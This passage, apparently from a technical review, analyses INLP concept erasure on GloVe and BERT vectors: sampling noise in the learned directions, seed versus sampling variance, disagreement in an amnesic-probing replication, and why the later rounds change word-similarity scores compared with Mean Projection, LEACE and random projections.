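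Suppose each class has $n$ examples with $d$ numbers each, and every number varies independently within its class with variance $\sigma^2$. Let $\delta$ be the true difference between the averages. An average of $n$ examples has an error of variance $\sigma^2/n$ in each coordinate, so the difference between two averages has an error of variance $2\sigma^2/n$. The estimate is therefore

$$\hat\delta = \delta + e, \qquad \mathbb{E}\lVert e \rVert^2 = \frac{2d\sigma^2}{n}.$$

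A second, independent sample gives $\hat\delta' = \delta + e'$. In a space with many dimensions, the errors $e$ and $e'$ are nearly orthogonal to each other and to $\delta$. The dot product of the two estimates is then about $\lVert\delta\rVert^2$, while each has a squared length of about $\lVert\delta\rVert^2 + 2d\sigma^2/n$. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\cos(\hat\delta, \hat\delta') \approx \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert^2}{\lVert\delta\rVert^2 + 2d\sigma^2/n}.$$

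The GloVe vectors have 300 dimensions, and 5,250 words per class remained after Ravfogel and colleagues set the test words aside. With these numbers and $\sigma = 1$, the error term is 600/5,250, or about 0.114.

| True difference in averages | Best possible accuracy | Cosine between two estimates | Angle between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84% | 0.97 | 14° |
| 1 | 69% | 0.90 | 26° |
| 0.5 | 60% | 0.69 | 47° |
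| 0.2 | 54% | 0.26 | 75° |
| 0.1 | 52% | 0.08 | 85° |

Two random directions in 300 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.06 in absolute value, so the two estimates in the last row hardly agree more than random directions would. The true difference shrinks from round to round, while the error term stays almost constant because it depends only on the numbers of dimensions and examples.

The top row resembles the second round on the real GloVe vectors. Ravfogel and Elazar report that gender accuracy was still 86% after they removed the first learned direction. As accuracy fell from there towards chance, the signal must at some point have become weak enough for sampling error to matter a great deal, but we can't tell from the table in which round this happened.

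The calculation is idealised in other ways too. With the nearest-average classifier, the procedure would end after one round on the training data, because the class averages would then coincide. SVMs and logistic classifiers leave part of the difference between the averages, as explained earlier, and the calculation only describes how precisely a sample can estimate a difference of that size. Real classifiers also have to estimate how the coordinates vary together, which adds error unless a penalty reduces it, and real vectors vary much more in some directions than in others.

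Training each round on one profession makes the estimates even noisier, because it reduces $n$. The roughly 256,000 training biographies average about 9,100 per profession. With vectors of BERT's length (768 numbers), a true difference of 0.3, and equal numbers of women and men, two samples the size of the whole training set give directions with a cosine of 0.88. For two samples the size of an average profession, the cosine is 0.21. If only 14.6% of the profession are women, as among the surgeons in De-Arteaga and colleagues' test data, it falls to 0.12, because the women's average is estimated from so few biographies.

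A noisy direction can look useful on the data that produced it. Even if the true difference in the GloVe-sized example is zero, the sample averages differ by about 0.34. A classifier that uses this difference is right on about 57% of its training examples but only 50% of new ones. This noise may be another reason for the long sequences that Ravfogel observed even on INLP's own training vectors.

### Seed variance and sampling variance

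The cosines in the table describe the effect of collecting a second set of words, not of rerunning the program on the same words with a new seed. The stand-in used here is the difference between two averages, which is always the same on fixed data, so the seed has no effect on it, however unreliable the direction may be.

Statisticians can separate the two kinds of variation for any numerical result $R$, such as a TPR gap. Let $D$ be the data, and let the seed control only the random choices made after the data are fixed. Then

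$$\mathrm{Var}(R) = \mathbb{E}_D[\mathrm{Var}(R \mid D)] + \mathrm{Var}_D(\mathbb{E}[R \mid D]).$$

The first term is the seed variance, the average spread between runs on the same data. The second is the sampling variance, the spread between datasets after averaging over seeds. Taking the mean over ten seeds divides the first term by ten and leaves the second unchanged. If ten runs of INLP on one dataset give similar answers, the training is stable across seeds, but another dataset could still give a different answer.

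Seed variance also tends to grow in later rounds, for a different reason. In the setting of the table, if a logistic classifier stops training with its average loss 0.001 above the minimum, its weights can be about 4 degrees from the best direction when the true difference is 2, and about 14 degrees when it is 0.1. The best weights are only a little over a sixth as long in the second case, so a small error changes their direction much more. Even 14 degrees is much less than the 85 degrees between the directions found from two independent samples.

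Two random splits of one dataset give directions that are more alike than those from independent samples, but not identical. Two splits of the GloVe words share about half of their training words, so their errors are partly the same. With 3,675 training words per class and a true difference of 0.1, two independent samples would give a cosine of about 0.06, but two splits of the same list would give about 0.52. Someone who judged stability from repeated splits would therefore greatly overestimate how stable the direction would be on new words.

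Seeds also control different things in different studies. Abraham and colleagues average all their results over five seeds, and each seed changes the BERT model whose predictions INLP is supposed to explain. Before INLP was applied, the predicted rating rose by 1.90 stars on average when a review's comments on food went from negative to positive, with a standard deviation of 0.03 between those models. The 2020 tweet experiment also used a small network that the researchers had trained themselves, and applied INLP to its hidden layer. If a new seed retrains the network, the coordinates of that layer may have different meanings, so the directions from two runs can't be meaningfully compared. The accuracies and TPR gaps can still be compared, but their spread then includes variation between networks as well as variation from INLP.

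## How much results differ between runs

Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021) give the clearest figures on INLP's spread in *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, where they ran it with ten seeds. They used the sentiment task from the 2020 tweet experiment, with training data at that experiment's most skewed ratio, 0.8, and balanced test data. They reported both the TPR gap and a true-negative gap, which is the same difference between groups for tweets of the other sentiment.

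### Ten seeds on tweets

| Method | Accuracy (%) | TPR gap (points) | True-negative gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 71.59 ± 0.05 | 31.81 ± 0.29 | 48.41 ± 0.27 |
| INLP | 68.54 ± 1.05 | 25.13 ± 2.31 | 40.70 ± 5.02 |
| One adversary | 74.25 ± 0.39 | 13.01 ± 3.83 | 28.55 ± 3.60 |
| Several adversaries | 74.08 ± 0.99 | 12.04 ± 3.50 | 31.76 ± 3.19 |
| Several adversaries, trained to differ | 74.52 ± 0.28 | 8.42 ± 1.84 | 24.74 ± 2.07 |

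The figures after ± are standard deviations over the ten runs. If INLP's results follow a bell curve, most runs would give a TPR gap between 20 and 30 points, and almost all would improve on the untreated classifier. The true-negative gap improves less reliably, by 7.7 points on average. That is only about one and a half standard deviations, so roughly one run in sixteen would show no improvement.

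Ravfogel and Elazar had contrasted INLP with the instability of adversarial training, but it is unclear from these numbers which is steadier. The TPR gap varied more with ordinary adversaries than with INLP, and the true-negative gap varied less. With ten runs of each method, chance is an unlikely explanation only if one standard deviation is at least about twice the other, and none of these four differences is that large. Only the adversaries trained to differ had a clearly steadier true-negative gap than INLP. On average, the adversarial methods had much smaller gaps than INLP and higher accuracy, by margins too large to come from variation between runs.

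A new seed also changed different things for different methods. For the adversarial models, it meant retraining a network. INLP works on fixed vectors, and Han and colleagues do not say what a new seed changed there. It may have affected only the training of the SVMs, or each run may have used vectors from a newly trained network. The untreated networks hardly differed in accuracy or bias, but that does not settle which, because networks that perform equally well can still have quite different hidden layers. Every run used the same split into training and test data, so the spread does not show how much results would vary with a new sample of tweets.

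### Five runs on biographies, tweets and word vectors

Iskander and colleagues ran INLP five times with random initialisation on several datasets. Retraining the final classifier causes some variation of its own, so their untreated classifiers are a useful reference.

| Data | Spread in accuracy, untreated → INLP | Spread in TPR gap, untreated → INLP |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies, BERT | ±0.06 → ±0.03 | ±0.16 → ±0.13 |
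| Biographies, RoBERTa | ±0.05 → ±0.05 | ±0.40 → ±0.05 |
| Tweets, DeepMoji | ±0.04 → ±1.14 | ±0.02 → ±0.77 |

INLP added no visible variation between runs on biographies, but it multiplied the spread in accuracy on tweets by almost thirty. Averaging the gap over 28 professions may make it vary less on biographies, but that can't explain why accuracy also varied so much less there. The spread for word vectors was closer to that for tweets. After INLP, linear classifiers identified the gender lean of GloVe words with an accuracy of 55.03 ± 1.29%.

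In the earlier tests on biographies, Ravfogel and colleagues reduced the gap for BERT to 9.5 points, whereas Iskander and colleagues reached only 13.52. The difference is about thirty times the standard deviation between runs, which was 0.13, so an unlucky seed is not a plausible explanation and the two setups must have differed in some way.

Results on tweets also differ more between papers than within them. INLP lowered the TPR gap by 21% in Han and colleagues' experiment, by 42% in Iskander and colleagues' experiment, and by two thirds in the most skewed condition of the 2020 experiment. The papers measure the gap slightly differently and start from different values, so these differences are not purely variability. Still, ±0.77 greatly understates the uncertainty about INLP's effect on tweets.

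Nor does ±0.77 include the uncertainty from the test set. Iskander and colleagues tested on about 8,000 tweets. If those divide evenly by race and sentiment, there are 2,000 in each combination, and a true positive rate of 60% has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{2000}} \approx 1.1 \text{ percentage points}.$$

The difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 1.5 points. All five runs share this error, so averaging them does not reduce it.

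### A replication with the opposite conclusion

In their work on amnesic probing, Elazar and colleagues treat a large drop in BERT's word-prediction accuracy as evidence that BERT was using the property INLP removed. That inference requires controls, because deleting hundreds of directions could reduce accuracy regardless of what those directions encode.

Their first control removes the same number of random directions. If that does as much damage as INLP, the experiment provides no evidence that BERT uses the property. The second control, for selectivity, restores the property. Elazar and colleagues append 32 numbers representing the word's correct label to each projected vector, then fine-tune the output layer. If accuracy recovers, losing that one property is enough to explain the damage.

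*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* ("the replication") repeated these tests and added Mean Projection and LEACE. The largest discrepancy was in fine-grained part of speech, which distinguishes, for example, singular from plural nouns. BERT predicts visible words with 94.12% accuracy before any information is removed.

| Method | Directions removed | Accuracy after removal | Accuracy after random removal |
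|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, original | 585 | 12.31% | 56.47% |
| INLP, replication | 765 | 14.60% | 4.86% |
| Mean Projection | 45 | 65.39% | 93.85% |
| LEACE | 45 | 70.96% | 94.01% |

INLP did far more damage than random removal in the original experiment, so BERT appeared to use part of speech. The replication did not provide this evidence, because random removal did more damage than INLP.

But INLP's own result changed little, from 12.31% to 14.60%. The control's result changed more, mostly because a different number of dimensions was removed. Random vectors are practically never linear combinations of one another, so removing 765 of them from a 768-dimensional space leaves three dimensions, while removing 585 leaves 183. A model with only three dimensions left per word will do badly whatever the other 765 contained.

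INLP left more than three dimensions in the replication. The rank of the test vectors fell from 739 to 122, so at most 646 of the 765 directions can have been independent. A fair control would therefore remove about 646 random directions. In the original paper's random controls, accuracy was 56.47% after 585 directions and 12.31% after 738. Linear interpolation gives about 39% at 646, which is a rough estimate from single random draws but well above INLP's 14.60%. With a control matched for rank, the replication would probably have supported the original conclusion.

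Mean Projection and LEACE provide more direct evidence. Each removed 45 directions and lowered accuracy by more than 20 points, while removing 45 random directions had almost no effect.

The replication's other measurements show how much each method changed the vectors. Cosine is the average cosine similarity between each vector before and after removal, so 1 means no change in direction. The last column gives accuracy after the correct labels were added back.

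| Property | Method | Directions removed | Fall in rank | Cosine | Accuracy with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | INLP | 779 | 629 | 0.31 | 87.06% |
| | Mean Projection | 41 | 12 | 0.83 | 96.75% |
| | LEACE | 41 | 31 | 0.92 | 96.58% |
| Part of speech, fine-grained | INLP | 765 | 617 | 0.37 | 92.23% |
| | Mean Projection | 45 | 16 | 0.80 | 96.81% |
| | LEACE | 45 | 34 | 0.95 | 96.83% |
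| Part of speech, coarse | INLP | 240 | 198 | 0.80 | 96.56% |
| | Mean Projection | 12 | −17 | 0.91 | 96.80% |
| | LEACE | 12 | 9 | 0.89 | 96.79% |

In one entry, Mean Projection appears to raise the rank by 17 for coarse part of speech, which is impossible because a projection cannot raise the rank of a set of vectors. Rounding is a likelier reason than the one the replication suggests, which is that the projection removed noise. A program that computes rank has to decide which tiny values count as zero, so the measured ranks and the figure of 646 are approximate.

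The cosines offer a check that doesn't depend on that decision. For an orthogonal projection, the cosine equals the fraction of a vector's length that survives. If the projection removes $k$ random directions out of $d$, this is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{d-k}{d}}.$$

The formula gives 0.83 for removing 240 of 768 directions, the same value the replication found for random removal. With 122 dimensions left, it gives 0.40, close to INLP's 0.37. So INLP left about 122 dimensions, whereas random removal left a cosine of only 0.05.

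The label results favour the newer methods. With INLP, accuracy for grammatical relations recovered only to 87.06%, so INLP had removed other useful information as well. Even 92.23% is not a full recovery, because Elazar and colleagues found that adding labels and fine-tuning raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points when nothing had been removed. Still, 92.23% is high for vectors that had lost more than 600 dimensions, so much of the drop to 14.60% must have occurred because the output layer could no longer use the information that remained in the vectors.

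### Were the seeds to blame?

The replication attributes the difference to seeds and starting weights, which it says determine how many rounds INLP needs. It also states that its figures come from a single run and that repeated runs, notably of INLP, gave similar results. These statements are hard to reconcile, because if seeds could change the number of rounds from 13 to 17, the repeated runs should also have differed from one another.

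The two papers tested the same three properties on visible and hidden words. The number of rounds is the number of directions divided by the number of classes.

| Property and setting | Rounds, original → replication | Accuracy after INLP | Accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation, visible | 18 → 19 | 7.05% → 8.74% | 12.31% → 4.67% |
| Part of speech (fine), visible | 13 → 17 | 12.31% → 14.60% | 56.47% → 4.86% |
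| Part of speech (coarse), visible | 22 → 20 | 61.92% → 72.95% | 89.65% → 90.21% |
| Grammatical relation, hidden | 20 → 18 | 4.67% → 16.96% | 4.67% → 9.24% |
| Part of speech (fine), hidden | 15 → 20 | 6.01% → 13.94% | 24.69% → 4.67% |
| Part of speech (coarse), hidden | 20 → 20 | 33.28% → 33.29% | 54.55% → 54.29% |

In the last row, the two laboratories happened to use the same number of rounds, and their INLP results agree to within 0.01 percentage points. Any differences in their random choices had no practical effect there. One match could be luck, but such close agreement would be unlikely if INLP's results depended heavily on the seed.

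The replication used fewer rounds than the original in two of the six cases. Its description gives a limit of 20 rounds and attributes it to the original, but the original's coarse part-of-speech run had 22. If the replication applied this limit, it may have stopped its own coarse part-of-speech run early, which would help explain why more accuracy remained.

The results for fine-grained part of speech on hidden words suggest that the programs may have differed systematically in how they trained their classifiers or combined their projections, which would affect every run whatever the seed. The replication removed 900 directions, more than the vectors have dimensions, and still left a measured rank of 320 and an accuracy of 13.94%. In the original, removing 820 directions for grammatical relations left nothing. Many of the replication's directions must therefore have repeated earlier ones,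 while the original's seem to have covered the whole space. Rounds that partly repeat earlier rounds remove less, so a run needs more of them.

The data may have differed too. Elazar and colleagues trained on 100,000 randomly chosen words, and the replication lists a training set of 1.1 million. Using a different sample, or more of the data, would change the directions but would not cause results to differ between repeated runs on the same sample.

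However, the replication trained classifiers on the untouched vectors twice, and for grammatical relations they scored 76.77% the first time and 74.65% the second. The original stopping rule allows a margin of one percentage point. If measurements near chance vary as much as these two did, a run could easily stop a round early or late. Seeds may well have contributed to the main discrepancy, but they are a poor explanation for it.

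### Identical seeds, different models

Fixing the seed does not always make runs identical. In *Are My Deep Learning Systems Fair?*, Qian, Pham and colleagues (2021) trained image classifiers with 22 debiasing techniques, along with five untreated baselines. They repeated each training run 16 times with the same seed, data, settings and hardware, which produced 432 models.

Computers round the result of each addition, so the order in which a graphics processor adds numbers can change the last digits of the sum. Software may also choose a different routine from one run to the next, depending on which is fastest or how much memory is free. These small differences grow over a long training run.

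One technique classified photographs of celebrities as attractive or not. Across runs, the difference between the rates at which it labeled men and women attractive ranged from 27.3% to 39.9%, with a standard deviation of 2.9 points. In another case, two runs fell on opposite sides of a 20% threshold used to judge fairness in a US court case. Comparing single runs could also make the worse method look better. One debiasing method scored 6.1% on a measure of bias in its best run, compared with 7.8% in a run of the baseline, but its average over 16 runs was 8.7%, worse than the baseline's 7.4%. In 14 of 154 comparisons, a researcher with one run of each method could have drawn the wrong conclusion about which was better.

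Qian and colleagues did not test INLP. INLP's linear classifiers need much less computation than a deep network and usually run on a CPU, where repeating a seed normally repeats the result. Results can still differ under a fixed seed if someone retrains the encoder before each run, because the new encoder may produce different vectors and INLP may then remove different directions.

### A design that would separate the causes

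A study could separate these sources by changing one at a time.

| What changes | What stays fixed | What one can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Seed of the linear classifiers | Encoder and training examples | Subspaces, accuracy, gaps |
| Training examples | Encoder and classifier seed | Subspaces, accuracy, gaps |
| Encoder | Training texts and classifier seed | Accuracy and gaps only |

The classifier seed should control shuffling, starting weights and, where INLP trains on one profession at a time, the order of the professions. If the results vary, further runs can separate the effects of these. For the second row, splitting the data into two halves that share no examples avoids the false agreement that overlapping samples produce. The third row leaves out subspaces because they can't be compared across separately trained encoders.

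Each comparison needs two versions, one in which every run has the same number of rounds and one in which each run follows its own stopping rule. If the results agree only in the first version, the stopping rule is causing the difference. For the amnesic probing dispute, it would be enough to run the original program on the original words with about thirty new seeds. If none of those runs needed 17 rounds for fine-grained part of speech, that would rule out seeds as an explanation.

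Changing one factor at a time misses cases where two factors act together, for example if seeds matter only on small samples. A fuller design would run ten seeds on each of ten samples. Let $s^2$ be the average variance between seeds within a sample, and $m^2$ the variance of the ten sample averages. Each average still contains a tenth of the seed variance, so the estimate of the variance due to the data is

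$$m^2 - \frac{s^2}{10}.$$

Ten seeds give only a rough estimate of the spread between runs. If the results follow a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation is 0.7 to 1.8 times the measured one. For INLP's TPR gap in Han and colleagues' experiment, the measured standard deviation is 2.31 points and the interval is 1.6 to 4.2 points. With five runs, the interval widens to 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured value.

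One should judge the overlap $\mathrm{tr}(QQ')/k$ between the subspaces that two runs remove against chance. Random subspaces overlap by $k/d$ on average, with a standard deviation of almost exactly

$$\frac{\sqrt{2}}{d}\left(1 - \frac{k}{d}\right).$$

For 35 of 300 directions, this is 0.117 ± 0.004. An overlap of 0.15 would already be far more than chance, though it would still mean that the two runs had removed mostly different directions. If the runs remove different numbers of directions, one divides by the smaller number, and the overlap expected by chance becomes the larger number divided by $d$. Rescaling makes results easier to compare:

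$$\frac{\text{overlap} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}}$$

is 0 for random subspaces and 1 when one subspace contains the other.

Random subspaces are too easy a comparison, however, because real vectors vary much more in some directions than in others, and a classifier may rely on those directions whatever its labels mean. Running INLP on labels reshuffled for each run would show how much overlap comes from the shape of the data alone. An experiment by Elazar and colleagues, who ran INLP on arbitrary word labels, suggests that this matters. Removing the resulting directions hurt BERT's predictions more than removing random directions did, but less than removing directions found with real grammatical labels.

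Overlap also counts every direction equally, including those along which the vectors hardly vary. Let $P$ and $P'$ be the final projections of two runs. For vectors centred on zero, the quantity

$$\frac{\sum_i \lVert Px_i - P'x_i \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert x_i \rVert^2}$$

measures how differently the runs treat actual data. Two runs could have a low overlap and still give nearly the same vectors, if they disagree only about directions that carry little. For hiring decisions, the most telling figure may be simpler still: the share of people whom the two final classifiers treat differently. Two runs can have identical TPR gaps and reject different women.

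These comparisons require little computing beyond INLP itself. The replication reports only one run because its computing resources were limited. On a laptop, its label test took 8 to 12 hours for each property and method, and the rest of the evaluation took another 4 to 6 hours. Comparing the matrices avoids most of that work.

### What a report of an INLP result should contain

The number of rounds means little unless the reader knows how the researchers chose it. *Balancing out Bias* (2021) gives an explicit rule, which is to take the setting with the smallest gap among those that keep accuracy on development data above a threshold. For the biographies, the best baseline reached 75.7%, and the threshold was 73.7%. A rule like this is better than choosing a round by eye, but the smallest of many noisy gaps will tend to understate the true gap. Researchers should therefore measure the gap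 for the chosen round on data they didn't use to choose it, and repeat the selection in every run. Akbari and colleagues avoid depending on one stopping point by plotting task accuracy against remaining information throughout removal, over five runs.

Variation between runs matters most when the differences being compared are small. Subramanian and colleagues compared three ways of applying INLP to several attributes in hate-speech detection. When they allowed a 10% loss in performance, using all 80 groups gave the fairest result. At 5%, treating the attributes separately was fairer than using the 80 groups, with average deviations of 0.079 and 0.086. They gave no standard deviations, so readers can't tell whether the difference at 5% is larger than the variation between runs. The same is true of Elazar and colleagues' finding that removing information about where phrases start and end improved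 BERT's predictions of visible words, by 0.21 and 0.32 points. Removing it made predictions of hidden words slightly worse.

Qian and colleagues surveyed 32 papers on fairness in deep learning from 2016 to 2020 and found that only 11 used repeated runs. An INLP paper that does repeat its runs should state what each seed changed, since "ten seeds" can mean ten shuffles of the same examples or ten new networks. It should also report how much the untreated model's results vary between runs. That comparison is needed to see, for example, that INLP added variation in Iskander and colleagues' experiments on tweets but not in those on biographies.

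A control that removes random directions should remove as many *independent* directions as INLP did. It should also be repeated with new random directions, because a single set may not be typical. Haghighatkhah and colleagues repeated one of their random-direction controls 500 times.

The remaining details are ordinary, but reporting them would have considerably shortened the argument over part of speech. They are the type of classifier, its penalty and stopping tolerance, the starting weights, the number of training examples and how the researchers sampled them, any limit on the rounds, and the accuracy of a newly trained classifier on examples held out from INLP. The final matrix $P$ from every run would be the most useful addition, because other researchers could use it to compute the rank, compare the subspaces and build a matched control without training any classifiers.

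## What the later rounds remove

After 35 rounds of INLP removed part of every GloVe vector, the similarities between vectors matched human judgments of word similarity more closely. Ravfogel and colleagues called this result surprising in 2020, because a projection can only lose information. They used SimLex-999 and other sets of word pairs that people had rated for similarity. The score is the rank correlation between the human ratings and the cosines between the two word vectors in each pair, so a score of 1 would mean that both put the pairs in the same order.

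Haghighatkhah and colleagues repeated the tests and added Mean Projection, which hides gender from linear classifiers in a single step.

| Test | Original vectors | Mean Projection | INLP, 35 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimLex-999 | 0.373 | 0.385 | 0.489 |
| WordSim-353, similarity | 0.695 | 0.690 | 0.799 |
| WordSim-353, relatedness | 0.599 | 0.589 | 0.698 |
| MTurk-771 | 0.684 | 0.691 | 0.728 |

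Ravfogel and colleagues guessed that many word vectors contain a large gender component that people ignore when they judge similarity, but they did not test this. If they are right, the long sequence of rounds was still useful because it removed traces of gender that Mean Projection missed.

Several results count against the guess. A neural network could still predict gender from the vectors with 85.0% accuracy after INLP and 81.6% after Mean Projection, so the Mean Projection vectors, which improved less, retained if anything less gender information. Haghighatkhah and colleagues also checked SimLex-999 by hand and found an explicitly gendered word in only 62 of its 999 pairs.

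Other methods that hide gender by removing one or two directions have no such effect on similarity either. In *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*, Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2022) removed the directions along which GloVe vectors covary most with gender. Removing two directions lowered linear accuracy from 100% to 50.2% and raised the SimLex score only from 0.37 to 0.39. In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel and colleagues brought accuracy close to 50% by removing one learned direction, and the score fell from 0.399 to 0.392. They used a different correlation coefficient, so their scores are not comparable with those in the table, but they clearly found no large rise.

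### Random directions in place of later rounds

Haghighatkhah and colleagues measured the SimLex score after every round. It stayed fairly level at first, rose mainly between rounds 8 and 14, and then levelled off. By round 8, a linear classifier could detect little gender information. With three classes, where guessing gives 33.3%, accuracy was 39.9% after six rounds and 34.9% after twelve.

Accuracy was still falling slowly towards chance while the score rose, so removing the last traces of gender may have caused the rise. To test this, Haghighatkhah and colleagues replaced the later rounds with projections along random directions, which they chose without using gender labels. They ran each version 500 times.

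| Treatment | SimLex-999 score | Share of INLP's rise |
|---|---|---|
| 35 INLP rounds | 0.489 | 100% |
| 8 INLP rounds, then 27 random projections | 0.486 | 97% |
| Mean Projection, then 34 random projections | 0.478 | 91% |
| 35 random projections | 0.447 | 64% |

Each score for the random versions is a mean, with a standard deviation of 0.009 between runs. INLP's score of 0.489 falls inside the 95% range of runs for both versions that began by removing gender, but outside the range for random projections alone, which ended at 0.46. From round 8 on, removing random directions therefore improved the score as much as removing directions learned from gender labels. Haghighatkhah and colleagues conclude that the improvement comes from reducing the number of dimensions in general.

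That is convincing for the later rounds, but it may not hold for the early ones. Starting with Mean Projection added 0.031 to the gain from random projections alone, whereas Mean Projection alone gained only 0.012. With 500 runs of each version, chance can't explain a difference of 0.031. The 2020 guess may therefore be partly right about the directions that do encode gender, even though most of the rise can be produced without gender labels.

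The comparison is also inexact, despite the nearly identical scores. If the INLP run used all three classes, its last 27 rounds may have removed as many as 81 directions, compared with 27 in the control.

### Why deleting a direction can help

A projection can improve similarity scores by deleting information that word vectors encode strongly but people ignore when judging similarity. Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, found that word frequency is one example. Word vectors share a large common component, and the rest of their variation is mostly along a few dominant directions that largely reflect how often a word occurs. Subtracting the common component and deleting the two most dominant directions raised the SimLex score of another set of GloVe vectors from 0.408 to 0.450. Scores improved on six of the seven tests they tried with GloVe, and the procedure did not use gender.

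*Unsupervised Post-processing of Word Vectors via Conceptor Negation* (2018) explains the effect by treating the cosine as a sum of how closely two word vectors agree in each direction. Suppose each vector has three numbers, the first reflecting frequency and the other two reflecting meaning, with "buy" at (3, 2, 0), its rarer synonym "procure" at (−3, 2, 0) and "river" at (3, 0, 2). The cosine between "buy" and "river" is 9/13, or 0.69, and the cosine between "buy" and "procure" is −5/13, or −0.38. Deleting the first number changes the cosine with "river" to 0 and the cosine with "procure" to 1, so "buy" is now closer to its synonym, as a person would judge it.

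Random projections can have the same effect if they tend to hit the dominant directions, and those of Haghighatkhah and colleagues did. They weighted their random choice by how much the vectors vary along each principal axis. Suppose 10 of 300 axes have a variance of 10 and the rest have a variance of 1, and the program draws each direction as if it were drawing a random word vector. After 35 draws, the share of variance removed along an axis with variance $\lambda$ is approximately

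$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda + \tau},$$

where $\tau$ takes the value that makes the 300 shares add up to 35, here about 8.8. The draws remove 53% of the variance along each dominant axis and only 10% along each of the others.

Directions drawn evenly from the whole space would remove about 12% along every axis. Dot products and squared lengths would shrink by the same factor on average, so the cosines would stay almost unchanged, with errors of around 0.02. Removing such directions would probably not have raised the score much, so "reducing dimensions in general" is too broad an explanation because it ignores which dimensions are removed.

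A later experiment supports this. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) trained projections of different ranks to make male-leaning, female-leaning and neutral GloVe words indistinguishable. On 196 pairs from WordSim-353, the original vectors scored 0.70. Removing 25 directions raised the score to 0.72, but removing 100 lowered it to 0.65 and removing 200 to 0.48. LEACE removed only two directions and scored 0.69.

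The directions removed in INLP's late rounds may resemble weighted random ones because, once little gender information is left, a classifier largely fits sampling error, as the earlier calculation of noisy directions showed. The error in a difference between class averages is largest along the axes where the vectors vary most. A classifier with a strong penalty on large weights learns a direction close to that difference, so its late directions would lean towards those axes. This would also explain the levelling off after round 14, if little was left by then of the components that distort similarity. Nobody has compared the INLP directions with the principal axes to check this.

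### Word associations, round by round

INLP's word-association scores also initially looked better than Mean Projection's. The tests measure whether male names are closer than female names to words for stereotypically male fields, and a score of zero means no difference.

| Association with gendered names | Original | 1 INLP round | 35 INLP rounds | Mean Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career or family | 0.738 | 0.278 | 0.008 | 0.173 |
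| Mathematics or art | 0.584 | 0.347 | 0.084 | 0.191 |
| Science or art | 0.467 | 0.203 | −0.310 | 0.110 |

In the last test, 35 rounds reversed the stereotype, and the reversed association was stronger than the association left after one round. The 2020 paper gave only p-values for these tests. Its p-value of 0.761 for science and art correctly indicated that no significant stereotype remained, but a p-value does not show that the association had changed sign.

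The scores fell to roughly the level of Mean Projection within two to four rounds and then rose again. They dropped sharply between rounds 20 and 25, long after linear classifiers could no longer predict gender. If the later rounds were removing ever subtler gender bias, we would expect the scores to approach zero gradually.

Random projections after Mean Projection again came close to INLP's results. On average, they gave the same score for career and family, a slightly higher score for mathematics and art, and a score near zero for science and art, where INLP had overshot. Random projections applied to the untreated vectors mostly made the associations stronger. Deleting dominant directions probably makes whatever remains stand out more, including gender if it hasn't already been removed.

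Haghighatkhah and colleagues treat these scores with caution because each set contains only eight words, so a few of them can change the result. Their round-by-round curve also comes from a single INLP run. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, by Ravfogel and colleagues, repeated INLP five times, and the scores already varied noticeably after one round. On that paper's scale, the science and art score was 1.63 for the untreated vectors and 1.03 ± 0.11 after one round of INLP, compared with 0.77 ± 0.01 after removing the competing method's single direction. Another run of INLP might well have its sharp drop at a different round, or not have one.

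### Changes among neighbouring words

The two methods differ most in how they affect a word's nearest neighbours. Ravfogel and colleagues listed the three nearest neighbours of 40 randomly chosen words, 120 in all, and judged that INLP did not harm them. Haghighatkhah and colleagues found that INLP had replaced 43 of the 120 neighbours, while Mean Projection had replaced 8.

Many of the new neighbours are good replacements. "Couch" lost "sitting" and "bed" and gained "couches" and "loveseat". "Seaside" lost "picturesque" and gained "seafront". "Initial" lost "prior" and "following" and gained two misspellings of "initial". The new neighbours are often rarer words with nearly the same meaning, as one would expect if the projection had weakened the influence of frequency. This kind of change raises scores on SimLex-999, because its ratings distinguish words that mean the same thing from words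 that only occur together.

Given names fared worse, with INLP replacing 56 of their 66 neighbours and Mean Projection replacing 24. After Mean Projection, "John" was still close to "James" and "William", and "Mary" had replaced "Paul" among its neighbours, as should happen when gender is hidden. After INLP, the nearest neighbours of "John" were "Deere", "Scatman" and "Betjeman". Ravfogel and colleagues interpreted such moves towards surnames as a loss of gender, since surnames have none. But Mean Projection shows that a method can hide gender without removing the information that "John" is a first name. INLP also removed some of that information, which a program that looks for names in text might need.

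The random-projection runs measured similarity and association scores but not neighbours, so it is unclear how many of the 43 changes came from late rounds, or whether removing random directions would have caused similar changes.

### What the random runs leave open

A SimLex score summarizes 999 word pairs in one number, so two procedures that delete different information could both average 0.486. The experiment therefore does not prove that every direction INLP found after round 8 was random. Some may have contained a little gender information, and the accuracy figures suggest that those between rounds 8 and 12 did. A sharper test would check whether each late classifier, trained as usual, predicts gender for words that INLP never used.

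It is also hard to say at which round the late phase begins. In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, gender could still be predicted from GloVe vectors at above-chance accuracy after INLP had removed 20 directions. Haghighatkhah and colleagues needed 10 to 15 rounds, which is compatible with that result if each of their rounds removed several directions. Someone who uses 15 rounds in a two-class setup could therefore stop while gender can still be predicted.

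The 500 runs cover one set of word vectors and one attribute, so they don't show what late rounds do in a network such as BERT. The matched random controls in amnesic probing are better evidence for that. For biographies, Ravfogel and colleagues provide some indirect evidence from the newer method in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*. Removing one direction from BERT's vectors was enough to hide gender from linear classifiers. Removing 100 instead lowered the RMS gap in true positive rates only from 0.109 to 0.102, and the correlation between a profession's gap and its share of women from 0.680 to 0.615. Profession accuracy fell from 78.86% to 77.28%. The extra directions may have improved fairness slightly, but the paper doesn't report how these figures vary between runs, and the 0.007 drop in the gap could be chance.

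## What goes wrong when the attribute is correlated with the task

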